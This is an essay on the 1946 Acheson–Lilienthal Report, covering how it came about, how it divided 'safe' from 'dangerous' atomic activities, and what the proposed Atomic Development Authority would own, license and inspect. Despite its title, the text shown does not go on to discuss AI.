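# The Acheson–Lilienthal Report: an international atomic authority, its line between safe and dangerous activities, and what such a line would be for AI

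## The 1946 report and the problem it addressed

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, formally *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, was a plan to prevent a nuclear arms race. Five consultants to the US State Department finished it on 16 March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, while nations and private firms could carry on the rest under licence. The report is named after Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, who chaired the committee that ordered the study, and David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, who chaired the board that wrote it.

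The United States had already promised to seek international control. On 15 November 1945, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada had issued an Agreed Declaration, which rested on three claims: the new weapons were more destructive than anything before them, there was no adequate military defence against them, and no single nation could keep a monopoly of them. Many Americans disputed the last claim because they thought no other country had the knowledge or industry to repeat the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The board pointed out that competent physicists everywhere knew the basic science, and that a bomb required much the same industry that countries were building anyway to raise their standard of living.

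In December 1945, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow and agreed to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet side insisted that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. The General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946, according to a history from Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The American delegate would need a proposal to present to it.

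### The board and its work

James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had appointed Acheson's committee on 7 January. Its other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen the government's wartime science; General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project; and the lawyer John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. Byrnes had asked them only to study the controls and safeguards that would protect the United States. At their first meeting, on 14 January, they decided that nobody could judge safeguards apart from the plan they were part of, and that the other countries on the commission would look to the American delegate for a plan. None of the five could work on it full time, so on 23 January they appointed a board of consultants who could.

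The board had four members besides Lilienthal. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where the bombs were designed. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas was a vice-president and technical director of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne was the vice-president in charge of engineering policy at General Electric.

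The board of consultants toured the plants at Oak Ridge and the laboratory at Los Alamos, and spent days with physicists, industrial engineers and geologists. From 25 February they met almost continuously. By their own account, they began pessimistic and far apart in their views, expecting only to list some alternatives with the strengths and limits of each, without recommending any. After a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. They showed Acheson's committee a draft in the first week of March and revised it through two rounds of discussion, and the committee sent the result to Byrnes on 17 March.

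The committee's covering letter praised the plan but also discussed what the United States would give up during the transition. Information, mines and plants would pass to the new authority in stages. The committee estimated that the first disclosures, which other governments would need just to debate the proposal, might save as much as a year for an advanced nation that could otherwise build atomic weapons in five years. It also pointed out that the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

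It is hard to tell how much of the design was Oppenheimer's. According to the Department of Energy's account, the board followed his lead in making the authority the centre of the plan. *The Manhattan Project*, a short history of the wartime programme, names him as the report's main author. Borghi (2019), in *Political Authority or Atomic Celebrity*, collects the participants' recollections. Acheson thought Oppenheimer had the most stimulating and creative mind in the group, and Groves recalled that "everybody genuflected". Borghi also traces the underlying idea to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had argued at Los Alamos that the openness of international science could be a model for relations between states. Most of this evidence is memory, or the work of later historians relying on memory, and the report has five signatories and doesn't credit any passage to one of them. But Oppenheimer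 was the only physicist on the board and the plan depends on technical distinctions, so the usual attribution is probably right, at least for the technical core.

### From ore to bomb, and from ore to power

Atomic energy in 1946 meant fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain very heavy atoms, the nucleus splits, giving off energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough of them do, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. A reactor (then called a "pile") holds the reaction at a steady rate, while in a bomb the reaction multiplies until the material blows itself apart, within about a millionth of a second.

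Uranium is the only natural substance that can keep such a reaction going, so every route to a bomb starts at a uranium mine. A refinery then reduces the ore to metal or to a uranium salt. Refined uranium will not explode, because more than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can. The two are isotopes, forms of one element with the same chemistry and slightly different weights. A bomb-maker can proceed from refined uranium in two ways.

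One is enrichment, or raising the share of uranium-235. Chemical reagents can't cleanly separate the isotopes, so the plant has to exploit a difference in weight of little more than one per cent. A gaseous diffusion plant, the type that matters most for the board's argument, pumps a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. The plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used vast amounts of power. Barnard and colleagues thought this would probably always be true of such plants, but added that it was "not a law of nature".

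The other way to get material for a bomb is to make it in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the used fuel, which is called reprocessing. The Manhattan Project made its plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State. Thorium, another heavy metal, cannot start a chain reaction, but in a reactor that already has uranium to drive it, it yields uranium-233, which can also be used in a bomb. Uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium are the fissile materials (the board wrote "fissionable"), and anyone who has enough of one of them only has to build the weapon itself.

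The board left fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, out of its scheme because it saw no prospect of maintaining such a reaction on earth in the foreseeable future. Hydrogen bombs were built within a decade, but they use a fission bomb as their trigger, so making them still required uranium.

A country that wants only electricity needs the same mine and refinery as one that wants a bomb. If it enriches uranium for reactor fuel, it also needs the same kind of enrichment plant. Its reactor produces heat for the turbines and, if the core contains uranium-238, unavoidably produces plutonium too. To use that plutonium as fresh fuel, the country must reprocess the spent fuel. Only the last step, making the weapon, has no civil counterpart. The board described the two programmes as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", and most of its reasoning follows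 from that. A government that has promised to use atomic energy peacefully can lawfully acquire everything except the finished bomb, and its neighbours have only its promise that it won't build one.

The board noted that responsible people had suggested forbidding atomic energy altogether, which would have removed the difficulty. It rejected the idea, partly because it did not believe anyone could suppress scientific inquiry for long. It also took the benefits seriously. A scientific panel including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi had advised the War Department that demonstration power plants were possible within a few years, and that radioactive materials for medicine and research would probably be worth more than the power.

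### Why the board rejected inspection as the only safeguard

In the first months after Hiroshima, most proposals called for nations to outlaw atomic weapons and for international inspectors to check that they kept the agreement. The board began with the same approach, helped by a technical committee that the Manhattan Project had set up to study inspection under Manson Benedict, a chemical engineer. The board unanimously concluded that such a system offered no prospect of security as long as nations went on producing their own fissile material. It still wanted inspectors, but in a scheme that would leave them far less to find out.

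Where civil and military steps coincide, an inspector cannot tell from watching a plant what its owners mean to do with the product. Inspectors must instead account for the material at every stage from the mine onwards and along every alternative route, because no single checkpoint is reliable enough. For one diffusion plant under national management, the board cited an estimate of 300 inspectors, who would check the books and measuring instruments and question employees of every rank. The board showed no working for this figure, which applies to one kind of plant, so it is best read as a rough indication of scale. The inspectorate would also have to keep track of where scientists and technicians worked, probably including students. Firms would have to expose some trade secrets to foreigners with legal immunity, which the board expected Americans to find as obnoxious as anyone else would.

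The board also doubted that inspection would attract able people. Inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, so they would need to know as much as the engineers they were watching. People with that knowledge could be building things instead. The board thought that a career of auditing others and looking for signs of bad faith would attract the sort of man who had once joined the Prohibition squads, whereas the growing airlines had no trouble hiring able young people. This is the weakest part of the case because it is a guess about human motives, supported by two analogies. The argument that civil and military steps overlap is firmer because it rests on physics.

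The board gave most weight to the political problems with inspection. Every inspection amounts to a challenge to the host country's good faith. Foreign ministries might come to accept this, but inspectors would be working among ordinary citizens, and sooner or later an official would obstruct, threaten or bribe an inspector, or another government would accuse an official of doing so. The more serious problem was that each government would know its rivals held material they could turn into bombs, and that an atomic attack might come without warning. Even a government that had signed the treaty sincerely could come to fear that others were cheating, which would give it a strong reason to start its own secret programme. Political scientists call such a spiral a security dilemma. The board expected competition for uranium to make it worse, and thought the forces behind that competition were stronger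 than those behind the existing rivalry over oil.

The board's case against inspection was a forecast rather than a proof, since no such international inspectorate existed in 1946. But the board had reason to think that more inspectors would not solve the problem, because the problem came from leaving the plants and the material under the control of rival states.

### Six criteria for an adequate plan

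Before describing their own scheme, Barnard and colleagues set down what any adequate plan would have to do:

1. Reduce the enforcement of a policy against atomic warfare to manageable proportions.
2. Give unambiguous and reliable danger signals when a nation takes steps towards atomic war, early enough for other nations to respond, alone or together.
3. Provide security if nations carry it out, and, if it fails or the international situation collapses, leave a nation such as the United States still relatively secure compared with any other.
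4. Do more than police and suppress: develop the benefits of atomic energy and encourage fundamental research.
5. Cope with new dangers as the field develops, which requires an organisation that can readily expand or contract.
6. Involve international action and minimise rivalry between nations in the dangerous parts of the field.

A ban with inspectors does badly on nearly all of these, if the board's account of it is right. The board proposed taking the dangerous steps away from nations altogether. If only the international authority may lawfully mine uranium or make plutonium, anyone else who does so is in breach, and inspectors no longer have to guess at their purpose. Nations would keep the activities that could not physically contribute to a bomb, including running reactors on "denatured" fuel, which is fissile material mixed with another isotope so that it does not readily explode.

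The third criterion is awkward because a breakdown halfway through the plan would have left the United States well ahead. It alone had bombs and knew how to make them, and it could keep making them for an unspecified time after the plan began. Washington found this reassuring, but it is hard to see why Moscow would have.

### What became of the report

The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946, according to its press release of 9 April (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). By then Truman had chosen Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and adviser to presidents, to represent the United States on the UN commission. Baruch disliked being tied to a document that was already public, and he threatened to quit unless Truman and Byrnes approved his revisions, according to the Brotherhood of the Bomb notes. They gave in. The proposal he presented on 14 June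 kept the international authority and added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that nations ban the weapons first and discuss verification afterwards. The commission voted on Baruch's plan on 31 December, with the Soviet Union abstaining, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. Borghi holds that Baruch's changes doomed the negotiations. The Department of Energy historians doubt that they had much chance anyway, because they find no sign that the Soviet government ever meant to negotiate seriously. They cite a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, who privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. If Sobolev was speaking for his government, the original report would hardly have done better. The Soviet Union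 tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

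## How the report divided safe from dangerous activities

Before it could give the dangerous activities to an international authority, the board had to say which activities those were. It did so in a short chapter called "'Safe' and 'Dangerous' Activities", with both adjectives in quotation marks. In that chapter, as the Department of State published it, an activity is dangerous if it offers a solution to any one of the three main problems of making atomic weapons:

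1. providing the raw materials;
2. producing plutonium and uranium-235 in suitable quality and quantity;
3. using these materials to make weapons.

A plant may offer a solution to a problem of bomb-making as it stands, or "by subtle alterations thereof". The second phrase covers plants that make nothing suitable for bombs today but could do so after fairly minor changes to how they operate. A safe activity cannot physically contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators decide, as long as it has minimal supervision.

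### Why one problem is enough, and why purpose does not count

A bomb-maker has to solve all three problems, but the board classed activities that helped with only one as dangerous because controls on the others might fail. A country with only a uranium mine can't build a bomb, and an illicit enrichment plant would have nothing to enrich if the world had perfect control of uranium. The report's chapter on the physics acknowledged that absolute control of uranium would be an adequate safeguard on raw materials. But the board did not count on absolute control. Some uranium might leak, and a country that had lawfully completed the other two steps could then use it to make a bomb. The board therefore classed mining as dangerous even though the miner would still need plants and ordnance works, and weapons facilities as dangerous even where someone else controlled the supply of fissile material.

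The board did not consider purpose when deciding whether an activity was dangerous, because civil and military work share most of their steps. It distrusted inspection for the same reason. The board called it a "red light" if anyone but the authority opened a uranium mine or started building a plutonium reactor, whatever the stated purpose, and wrote that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal" (Department of State).

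Classifying activities by physical capacity has a further advantage, which the board did not spell out: the classification still holds after a coup. Governments can change their minds, or fall, much faster than anyone can dismantle a plant, so a classification by purpose may not last. But the capacity test also covers many people with no interest in bombs, such as those in the few industries that already used uranium and thorium in 1946. The board answered that the authority would supply these industries.

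### Quantity and quality

Taken literally, the second problem would make a speck of plutonium in a university laboratory dangerous. The board therefore allowed for quantity. It saw no need to treat material or a plant as dangerous if the amount of material, or the plant's rate of production, was small compared with what a weapon needs. It also allowed for quality, because it believed that denatured material could not be used for an effective bomb until someone removed the added isotope, which would take a complex plant and considerable skill. It combined the two conditions as follows.

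| Fissile material at the installation | Denatured | Not denatured |
|---|---|---|
| Too little for a bomb | Safe | Safe with some supervision |
| Enough for a bomb | Safe with some supervision | Dangerous |

The board was less sure of the two middle verdicts than a table suggests, writing only that such installations "might also be regarded as safe". It also qualified the first verdict. A reactor with a small, denatured core is safe only if it does not itself make large quantities of material suitable for bombs, so a licensing official would have to check what comes out of a plant as well as what goes in. The dangerous category includes large amounts of material that are "not necessarily denatured", so a plant holding such amounts would count as dangerous if its operator could choose whether to denature them.

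The board did not say anywhere in the chapter how many kilograms count as small, probably because the amount of material in a bomb was still secret. Bernard Baruch gave no figure either in his June speech to the UN commission, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), which reserved to the authority the production of fissile material "in dangerous quantities". A treaty would have needed a figure. Both conditions also concern fissile material, so they are little help in classifying a mine and no help in classifying the work of designers who are planning a better bomb on paper, which is dangerous even if there is no plutonium in the building.

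On 9 April, twelve days after the report came out, the Department of State released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and his fellow board member Thomas. They explained that an operation could be safe because of the nature of the plant, the materials, or "the ease of inspection and control". Unlike the first two, the ease of inspection depends partly on the host country, so which operations counted as safe did not depend on physics alone.

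### The seven classes

The board then applied its criteria to the field as it stood in 1946 and arrived at a numbered list. The first three classes are safe and the other four dangerous:

1. The use of radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry.
2. Small reactors on denatured fuel.
3. Large power reactors on denatured fuel, with supervision.
4. Prospecting, mining and refining of uranium and, "to a lesser extent", thorium.
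5. Enrichment of uranium-235 by any known method.
6. The operation of reactors that make plutonium, and of the plants that extract it.
7. Research and development in atomic explosives.

Tracers are small amounts of radioactive material that a researcher can follow through a body or a chemical process. The board called them perhaps the clearest case of a safe activity and saw no reason to limit them.

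The small reactors that the report classed as safe could make radioactive materials that decay too quickly to be shipped from a distant plant. They would also give physicists, chemists and biologists far stronger sources of neutrons and gamma rays than any they had, and the board thought this might be one of the most important uses of fission. Their power would be too low to produce a militarily significant amount of fissile material.

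The report's wording on thorium is weaker because thorium is no use to a bomb-maker without uranium. The board wanted to control thorium mainly to make up for errors in controlling uranium.

Electric power appears on both sides of the list. The plutonium reactors in class 6 give off large amounts of heat, which the authority could turn into electricity and hand over to the host country. Unlike the power reactors in class 3, they convert uranium into plutonium while they run.

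### The power reactor as the marginal case

The board described class 3 as "more marginal from the standpoint of safety". It had in mind reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, which would hold too much fissile material to be classed as safe on quantity. Their classification as safe would have to rest on the quality of their fuel and on several other conditions.

The core would contain no uranium or thorium beyond the denatured fuel, so the reactor would use up its fissile material without making more. The design would include no provision for adding either metal later. Any iron or lead parts the structure needed would be non-removable, so that nobody could swap them for uranium or thorium. The authority would review the design and perhaps inspect the construction, and its engineers would visit often.

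A government that wanted bombs from such a reactor would have to shut it down, remove the intensely radioactive fission products from the fuel, separate the fissile material from the denaturant, and set up plants to make weapons. The board estimated that it might take the government two or three years to produce a small number of bombs.

These conditions matter a great deal because the power reactor comes close to failing the board's own test. Replacing a few tonnes of inert metal with thorium looks very much like a "subtle alteration". The board replied that good design and a few visitors could prevent the swap, which is plausible for a reactor that the authority has watched since the design stage. The conditions also leave a gap when the fuel is uranium. The obvious isotope for diluting uranium-235 is uranium-238, so a core of denatured uranium would make some plutonium even if nobody tampered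 with it. Baruch was more guarded than the board about the whole class, and *The Baruch Plan* opened power production to nations only "to some extent".

The safe reactors would also depend on dangerous ones for their fuel. The board estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from the dangerous reactor that made its fuel. It gave no derivation, but the figure can be roughly derived. In a reactor full of uranium, each fission releases energy and leaves very roughly one spare neutron, which can turn a uranium-238 nucleus into plutonium. When that plutonium nucleus later splits in a safe reactor, it releases about the same amount of energy. This reasoning applies only to plutonium fuel, because uranium-235 comes from an enrichment plant, which consumes power and produces none. The lecture notes in Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the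 Baruch Plan* also treat the estimate as applying to denatured plutonium.

On this estimate, about half of a large atomic power industry would always be an international monopoly. The share would be far higher at the start, since no nation could run a safe power reactor until the authority had built its own plants and accumulated a stock of denatured fuel. The board expected that to take several years and welcomed the delay because it left time to study how to supervise the reactors. It also acknowledged that no atomic energy programme can be safe at every stage regardless of its operators' motives. National operation of the safe activities therefore depended on a trusted international authority running the dangerous ones.

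### Five installations

A hospital laboratory that uses radioactive tracers needs no restriction, because it has no uranium ore, no fissile material and nothing to do with weapons, and so helps with none of the three problems. Its supplier needs almost as little restriction. The authority's large reactors could produce the raw isotopes, and the board wanted national firms to separate and purify them, which is complicated chemical work but no threat to security.

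Suppose one country has a dozen small research reactors, all on denatured fuel. Each falls in the safe corner of the table, but the government could pool them. The board considered almost exactly this case and concluded that even "a dozen or more" in one country would pose no real danger, provided that each stayed below a prescribed power level. Whether that is right depends on the level, which the board did not give. According to Nuclear Policy 101, a government might need ten years or more to divert enough plutonium for one weapon from such small reactors. If that figure describes a single reactor, a dozen could do it in about ten months. The country would still need a plant to extract the plutonium, and building one would be a plain breach under class 6. Even so, a sensible licensing rule would have to cap the combined power of a country's reactors as well as the power of each.

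A 500-megawatt reactor running on denatured fuel is in the middle of the board's range for class 3. It holds enough material for a bomb, but in denatured form, and it makes little or no more. It is safe with supervision, under the conditions above. The authority would run roughly another 500 megawatts of reactors elsewhere to supply it with plutonium.

The same reactor becomes dangerous if its operators add thorium. Neutrons from the denatured fuel turn thorium into uranium-233, which chemists can separate from the remaining thorium because the two are different elements. They don't need the isotope-separation plant that a thief of the original fuel would need. The reactor is then making undenatured bomb material, which violates the board's proviso about output. The visits matter because the building looks the same from outside. Adding natural uranium instead would also make the reactor dangerous,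 since it would yield plutonium. Nuclear Policy 101 nevertheless lists natural uranium among the materials that the board considered safe, which is hard to reconcile with the board's insistence on keeping it out of licensed power reactors.

The small enrichment plant is harder to classify because the board's general rule and its list conflict. Under the rule's quantity condition, a plant that produces much less than a bomb's worth might count as safe. But Class 5 has no exemption for size, and the board wrote elsewhere that building "any primary reactor or separation plant" would be illegal. The list is the better guide. Owners of a small plant can stockpile its product or enlarge the plant. More importantly, enrichment can remove the denaturant from uranium fuel. The twelve scientists explained in April that this would require plants of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though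 smaller, and that with such plants ready to operate, significant bomb production might be only some months away (Department of State). One small enrichment plant could therefore invalidate the case for treating every denatured-uranium reactor in the country as safe. The board classified installations one at a time, but some of its classifications hold only if certain other installations do not exist nearby.

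### Why the board did not reserve everything

A complete international monopoly on atomic activities would have avoided these borderline decisions, because there would be no marginal reactors outside the authority to supervise. The board rejected the idea mainly because it thought people would not put up with it. A total monopoly would disrupt industrial practice in the United States and elsewhere. People would resent its restrictions, and in time the whole plan might lose support, including the parts that security required. The board also expected a monopoly to cause a milder form of the irritation, suspicion and deceit that it feared from a large inspectorate.

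The board's second argument concerned the authority itself. If universities and firms worked on reactors and isotopes, the authority's experts would have outsiders to talk to and, in some areas, to compete with. The board hoped this would protect the authority from "bureaucratic inbreeding". In its chapter on organisation, it also called for a purposeful effort to keep the national and private field as broad and varied as possible, so that centralised power would not "make the price of security seem too high" (Department of State).

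Both arguments are forecasts about institutions, but reasonable ones, and the first is hard to dismiss because the plan needed the consent of governments with industries to protect. In this chapter, the board did not weigh the obvious drawback that engineers trained on licensed reactors would also learn a good deal about how to run an unlicensed one.

### Who may redraw the line

The board wrote that the distinction between safe and dangerous activities could be useful "without being completely sharp or fixed for all time", and it predicted that the line "will not stay fixed". It thought the line might move if someone found a way to make an effective bomb from denatured material, which it considered doubtful but not impossible in principle. The line might also move if enrichment plants no longer had to be huge, or if other elements could replace uranium. The board was aiming for arrangements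 with a reasonable prospect of lasting a decade or two, and it argued that bringing a new material into a working system would be far easier than setting the system up.

The scientists' statement of 9 April lowered the public's confidence in one class of safe activity but did not reclassify anything. The board had written that no known method could make effective explosives from denatured material. The scientists conceded that in some cases denaturing would only make a weapon much less effective, though they still expected denaturing to help. Nuclear Policy 101 is therefore partly right to treat the statement as an early case of the line moving.

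The list would eventually have to change, and the board only partly answered who should change it. It expected the authority's charter to define the areas that were clearly dangerous and those that seemed clearly safe. For the areas in between, and for later changes, the board expected in the Department of State text that some questions would need the approval of individual nations, some would need only that of a UN body such as the Security Council, and the authority would settle others by administrative action. It did not say which questions belonged in which group. It called the problem difficult and left it to the drafters of the charter.

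The gap matters most when an activity has to be moved from safe to dangerous. Suppose that, five years in, the authority's researchers discover a practical bomb design that works with denatured plutonium. Every licensed power reactor containing such fuel would then count as dangerous. If individual nations must approve the change, those with the most reactors have the most reason to refuse. If the decision goes to the Security Council, any permanent member can veto it. The authority could act fastest and would understand the physics best, but it would be enlarging its own monopoly at the expense of national industries. To justify the change, it might also have to reveal that the fuel those countries already hold could be used to make bombs.

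The authority would have some leverage that required no vote. It would still own the leased fuel, and because power reactors need new fuel from time to time, it could refuse to supply more, which would eventually shut a reactor down. Cutting off supply would not recover the fuel already in the core, however, and the board listed the withdrawal of activities from national hands among its open questions (Department of State).

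The board did settle how competent the authority must be. It wrote that no agency could "deserve confidence" unless it was qualified to keep re-examining the line. That is a good reason to let the authority advise on where the line should run, but it doesn't show that the authority should have the last word. Knowing that a reactor has become dangerous doesn't give the authority the right to take it away from the country that built it.

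Baruch kept the report's movable line and, like the report, did not say who would move it. In *The Baruch Plan* he called the line "not hard and fast" and asked for a way to re-examine and revise it. He also wanted penalties for anyone who ran a dangerous project without a licence, so a revision could turn a lawful power plant into a punishable one. He wanted to lift the veto only for punishment, so a permanent member could presumably still have blocked any revision that came before the Security Council. Once a revision had passed, however, that member could not have used its veto to protect anyone who ignored it.

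## What the Atomic Development Authority would own, run and license

The board assigned the four dangerous classes of activity to the authority itself, which would therefore have resembled a large mining and energy company more than a police force. In its summary of the plan, published by the Department of State, the board said the authority could be a UN commission or an international corporation, provided that it could own and lease property, mine, manufacture, do research, license, inspect and sell. A treaty would create it and define its powers, and it would recruit its staff from many countries.

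### Mines, plants and by-products

The authority would own, or control under a lease, every deposit that held useful quantities of uranium or thorium. Its geologists would survey the world continuously, its engineers would run every mine and refinery, and the refined metal would go into its own stockpiles. Under the chapter on functions in the Department of State text, the authority would also sell the vanadium and radium its mines produced as by-products, presumably through ordinary commercial channels.

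The authority would also build and run the successors to Oak Ridge and Hanford. The existing reactors ran too cool to generate electricity, so one of its first research tasks would be to design production reactors whose heat could drive turbines. The board did not want the authority to become an electricity company. It could hand over the power at the bus bar, the point where a station's output enters the grid, or supply steam and leave the generators to the host country. The host would decide who received the electricity.

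The authority would plan the plants as well as guard against theft from them, so it could choose designs that were easy to check, whereas an inspector who arrived after a government had built its plant could not. The authority might leave a deposit unmined because nobody could account reliably for its output, or prefer one method of enrichment because it was easier to control.

The board planned large-scale inspection only for raw materials, where the geological survey would account for much of it. Elsewhere it relied on what the authority's staff would learn from their ordinary work. Its power engineers, for example, would know a good deal about each country's electricity supply, which would help them notice a secret enrichment plant. If the authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it would take its evidence to a body such as the International Court. If the evidence satisfied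 the Court, it would ask the government to let the authority's staff in. The board did not explain what would happen if the government refused, and it acknowledged that the idea raised many unanswered questions.

### One licence from application to inspection

A university physics department that wanted a small research reactor would have to go through its own government, because the board expected the authority to deal with nations, not private groups within them. The government would submit the design, and the authority's engineers would check that the reactor stayed below the prescribed power level and suggest improvements. If they approved it, the government would receive a licence to build and operate the reactor and a lease on the denatured plutonium or uranium-235 to fuel it.

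From time to time after that, the authority would send some of its own researchers to work at the laboratory and inspect it during the same visit. The board thought that a reactor of this size needed very little inspection. The licence and lease would give the visitors the right to enter, so the authority wouldn't need to accuse anyone of wrongdoing first.

Ownership of the fuel matters for the same reason. Because the fuel would belong to the Authority, a government that diverted it or kept the visitors out could not claim to be managing its own resources. Diverting the fuel would be taking the Authority's property, and keeping the visitors out would break the terms on which the government held it.

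The lease gives the authority less practical leverage over a research reactor than over a power reactor. Splitting a gram of uranium-235 releases roughly a megawatt-day of heat, so a 100-kilowatt research reactor would use only about 40 grams a year and could run for a long time on its first load. The university could therefore ignore a threat to stop deliveries. A reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat would use more than half a kilogram a day, so its owner would soon need more fuel from the authority. The board could tolerate having less leverage over the research reactor because it held too little material to matter.

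The double role of the visitors is harder to judge. A researcher who understands the experiment will notice more than an auditor would, and the board attached "great weight" to having the same people develop atomic energy and control it. But a scientist who wants to be invited back has a reason to overlook small irregularities. The United States later faced a similar problem. Congress abolished the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because critics thought that one agency could not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. The board would presumably have answered that the authority kept the really dangerous plants for itself, so a lenient visitor could do only limited harm.

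### Strategic balance

Every plant the authority owned would stand on some nation's territory, and the board did not believe the authority could hold it by force against that nation. A United Nations guard might be desirable, but it would be "little more than a token". In the chapter on organisation, the board proposed instead that the charter spread plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs. The board called this a strategic balance.

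There was no such balance in 1946, when Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States. Other countries could either trust American intentions or start secret programmes. To create a balance, the authority would have to build dangerous plants in countries that had none, which would put much of the machinery for making bombs within reach of several more nations. The board planned to limit this risk by keeping stocks of nuclear material small and, where practical, denatured or too dilute for bombs. It estimated that a country that seized a plant would still need a year or more to produce enough weapons to influence a war.

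If one host did seize a plant, the board expected the other hosts to seize theirs. In the chapter on the transition in the Department of State text, it wrote that the plan would give Americans time, "if we take over the available facilities, to prepare for atomic warfare". An arms race would then follow from a roughly equal start, which is much better than a surprise attack. But this protects only countries that have a plant or a reliable ally with one, and the board promised an end to insecurity only for "the major powers".

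It also assumes that the other hosts would act in time. Spreading the plants would give governments the means to respond but would not ensure that they used them. John Hancock, a banker on Baruch's staff, doubted that they would after hearing Oppenheimer explain the plan at Baruch's home on 5 April 1946. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, he recalled that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, yet the other powers had not prepared.

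The board wrote of seizure by "any one nation" and did not discuss what would happen if several hosts acted together. If the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union each had one plant of equal size, the four nations would be in balance, but a Soviet planner would see three plants against one. If the authority gave the Soviet Union three plants to even the sides, Britain would face a country with three times its capacity. No distribution can balance both nations and alliances unless the alliances have the same number of members, and alliances can change faster than anyone can move a plant. The UN commission decided in its second report, in September 1947, that the principles of distribution should be set in the treaty and not by the agency, which would have kept the agency out of the dispute but left it unresolved.

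Counting plants is also a poor measure when their output differs. If one reactor makes 20 kilograms of plutonium a month and another makes five, and each host country seizes its reactor, the first could build bombs four times as fast. The authority could ship the surplus abroad, but this would equalise only the stocks, not the rates of production. To equalise the rates, it would have to run the better plant below capacity or build more plants elsewhere, which would mean losing money and electricity. Mines are harder to balance because rich deposits cannot be moved. The board asked which mines the authority should work when it did not need all of them, but gave no rule for choosing. Even with equal plants, countries with more people who knew how to make a bomb would have an advantage, and at the start nearly all of those people would be American.

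### Questions left to the charter

The board left the charter's drafters to decide how the authority would compensate the countries and companies whose ore it took over, and who would pay for the first plants. It asked only that nations' contributions and benefits be in fair proportion. These were large omissions, since a country with rich deposits could not judge the offer without knowing what it would be paid.

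The board suggested that some organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the authority much as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget oversaw American agencies. The comparison does not hold for the Security Council, because a permanent member could veto the authority's budget and halt its work, whereas a congressional committee decides by majority. The board hoped that a mixed staff and constant dealings over licences would keep governments in touch with the authority, but it did not propose a voting rule.

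The authority would have to place its own production reactors, the dangerous type, according to the strategic balance, though the host country could choose the site within its borders. The board suggested allocating safe power plants by competitive bids. A country with cheap water power would bid little, while one that depended on expensive coal would bid up to nearly what the coal cost it, so the plants would go where they saved the most money. This works only if the countries with the greatest need can pay, and the board did not discuss those that could not.

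### The staged transfer

The authority could not take over everything on its first day. The board reluctantly added a chapter on the transition because Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush argued to his colleagues that the Soviet Union would be the stronger power if the United States gave up the bomb in a single step, because the Soviet Union had kept a large army while the United States had sent most of its soldiers home.

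In the covering letter to the report by Barnard and colleagues, the committee suggested an order for the transfer of physical control and another for the release of information. Put together, they look roughly like this:

| Point in the transition | What the authority takes over | What the United States discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation at the UN | Nothing | What other governments need to judge whether the plan could work |
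| Authority established | Raw materials | Most of the remaining scientific knowledge |
| Industrial production | Enrichment plants and plutonium reactors | Technical know-how |
| Explosives | Weapons research and control of explosives | How to build a bomb |

The board considered only the beginning of this sequence essential. Control of raw materials had to come first because the rest of the plan depended on it, and the charter might require the authority to certify that it had this control before moving on. Meanwhile, the authority could set up laboratories, allow the use of tracers and small research reactors, and start accounting for production in the American plants. The board thought many schedules would work for the later transfers, including those of Los Alamos and the stock of finished bombs. It left the choice to negotiation because the timing would affect whether governments accepted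 the plan, but not whether the authority could operate.

Under any schedule that started with raw materials, the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign geologists early, while the United States could keep its bombs until near the end. If the process stopped halfway, the Soviet government would have revealed much about its territory and the Americans would still have their lead. The British physicist Patrick Blackett made a related complaint about Baruch's version of the plan. According to a 1948 review of his book in The Spectator, he feared that the later stages, in which the Americans would dispose of their bombs, might never come. The board warned Washington that the authority might never come into being if the United States was too cautious about releasing information, but this warning gave other governments no guarantee.

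### Objections to so large an authority

Gromyko told the Security Council on 5 March 1947 that the authority's unlimited control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs, according to the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. He added that international management, carried to its logical conclusion, would lead countries to divide the profits according to their shares.

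The board had tried to meet such objections by limiting the authority's reach. The authority would leave safe activities to nations, deal with governments rather than their citizens, and need a court's support to enter a suspected site outside its existing rights of access. The board also hoped that surveyors would need less access as they ruled areas out, but it wanted the authority to keep the right to re-survey any region at any time in the light of new knowledge. That right alone could have been reason enough for a government as secretive as the Soviet one to reject the plan. The UN commission's majority later described the agency's ownership as a trust held jointly for the member states, which clarified who would benefit from the property but did not reduce the agency's access to it.

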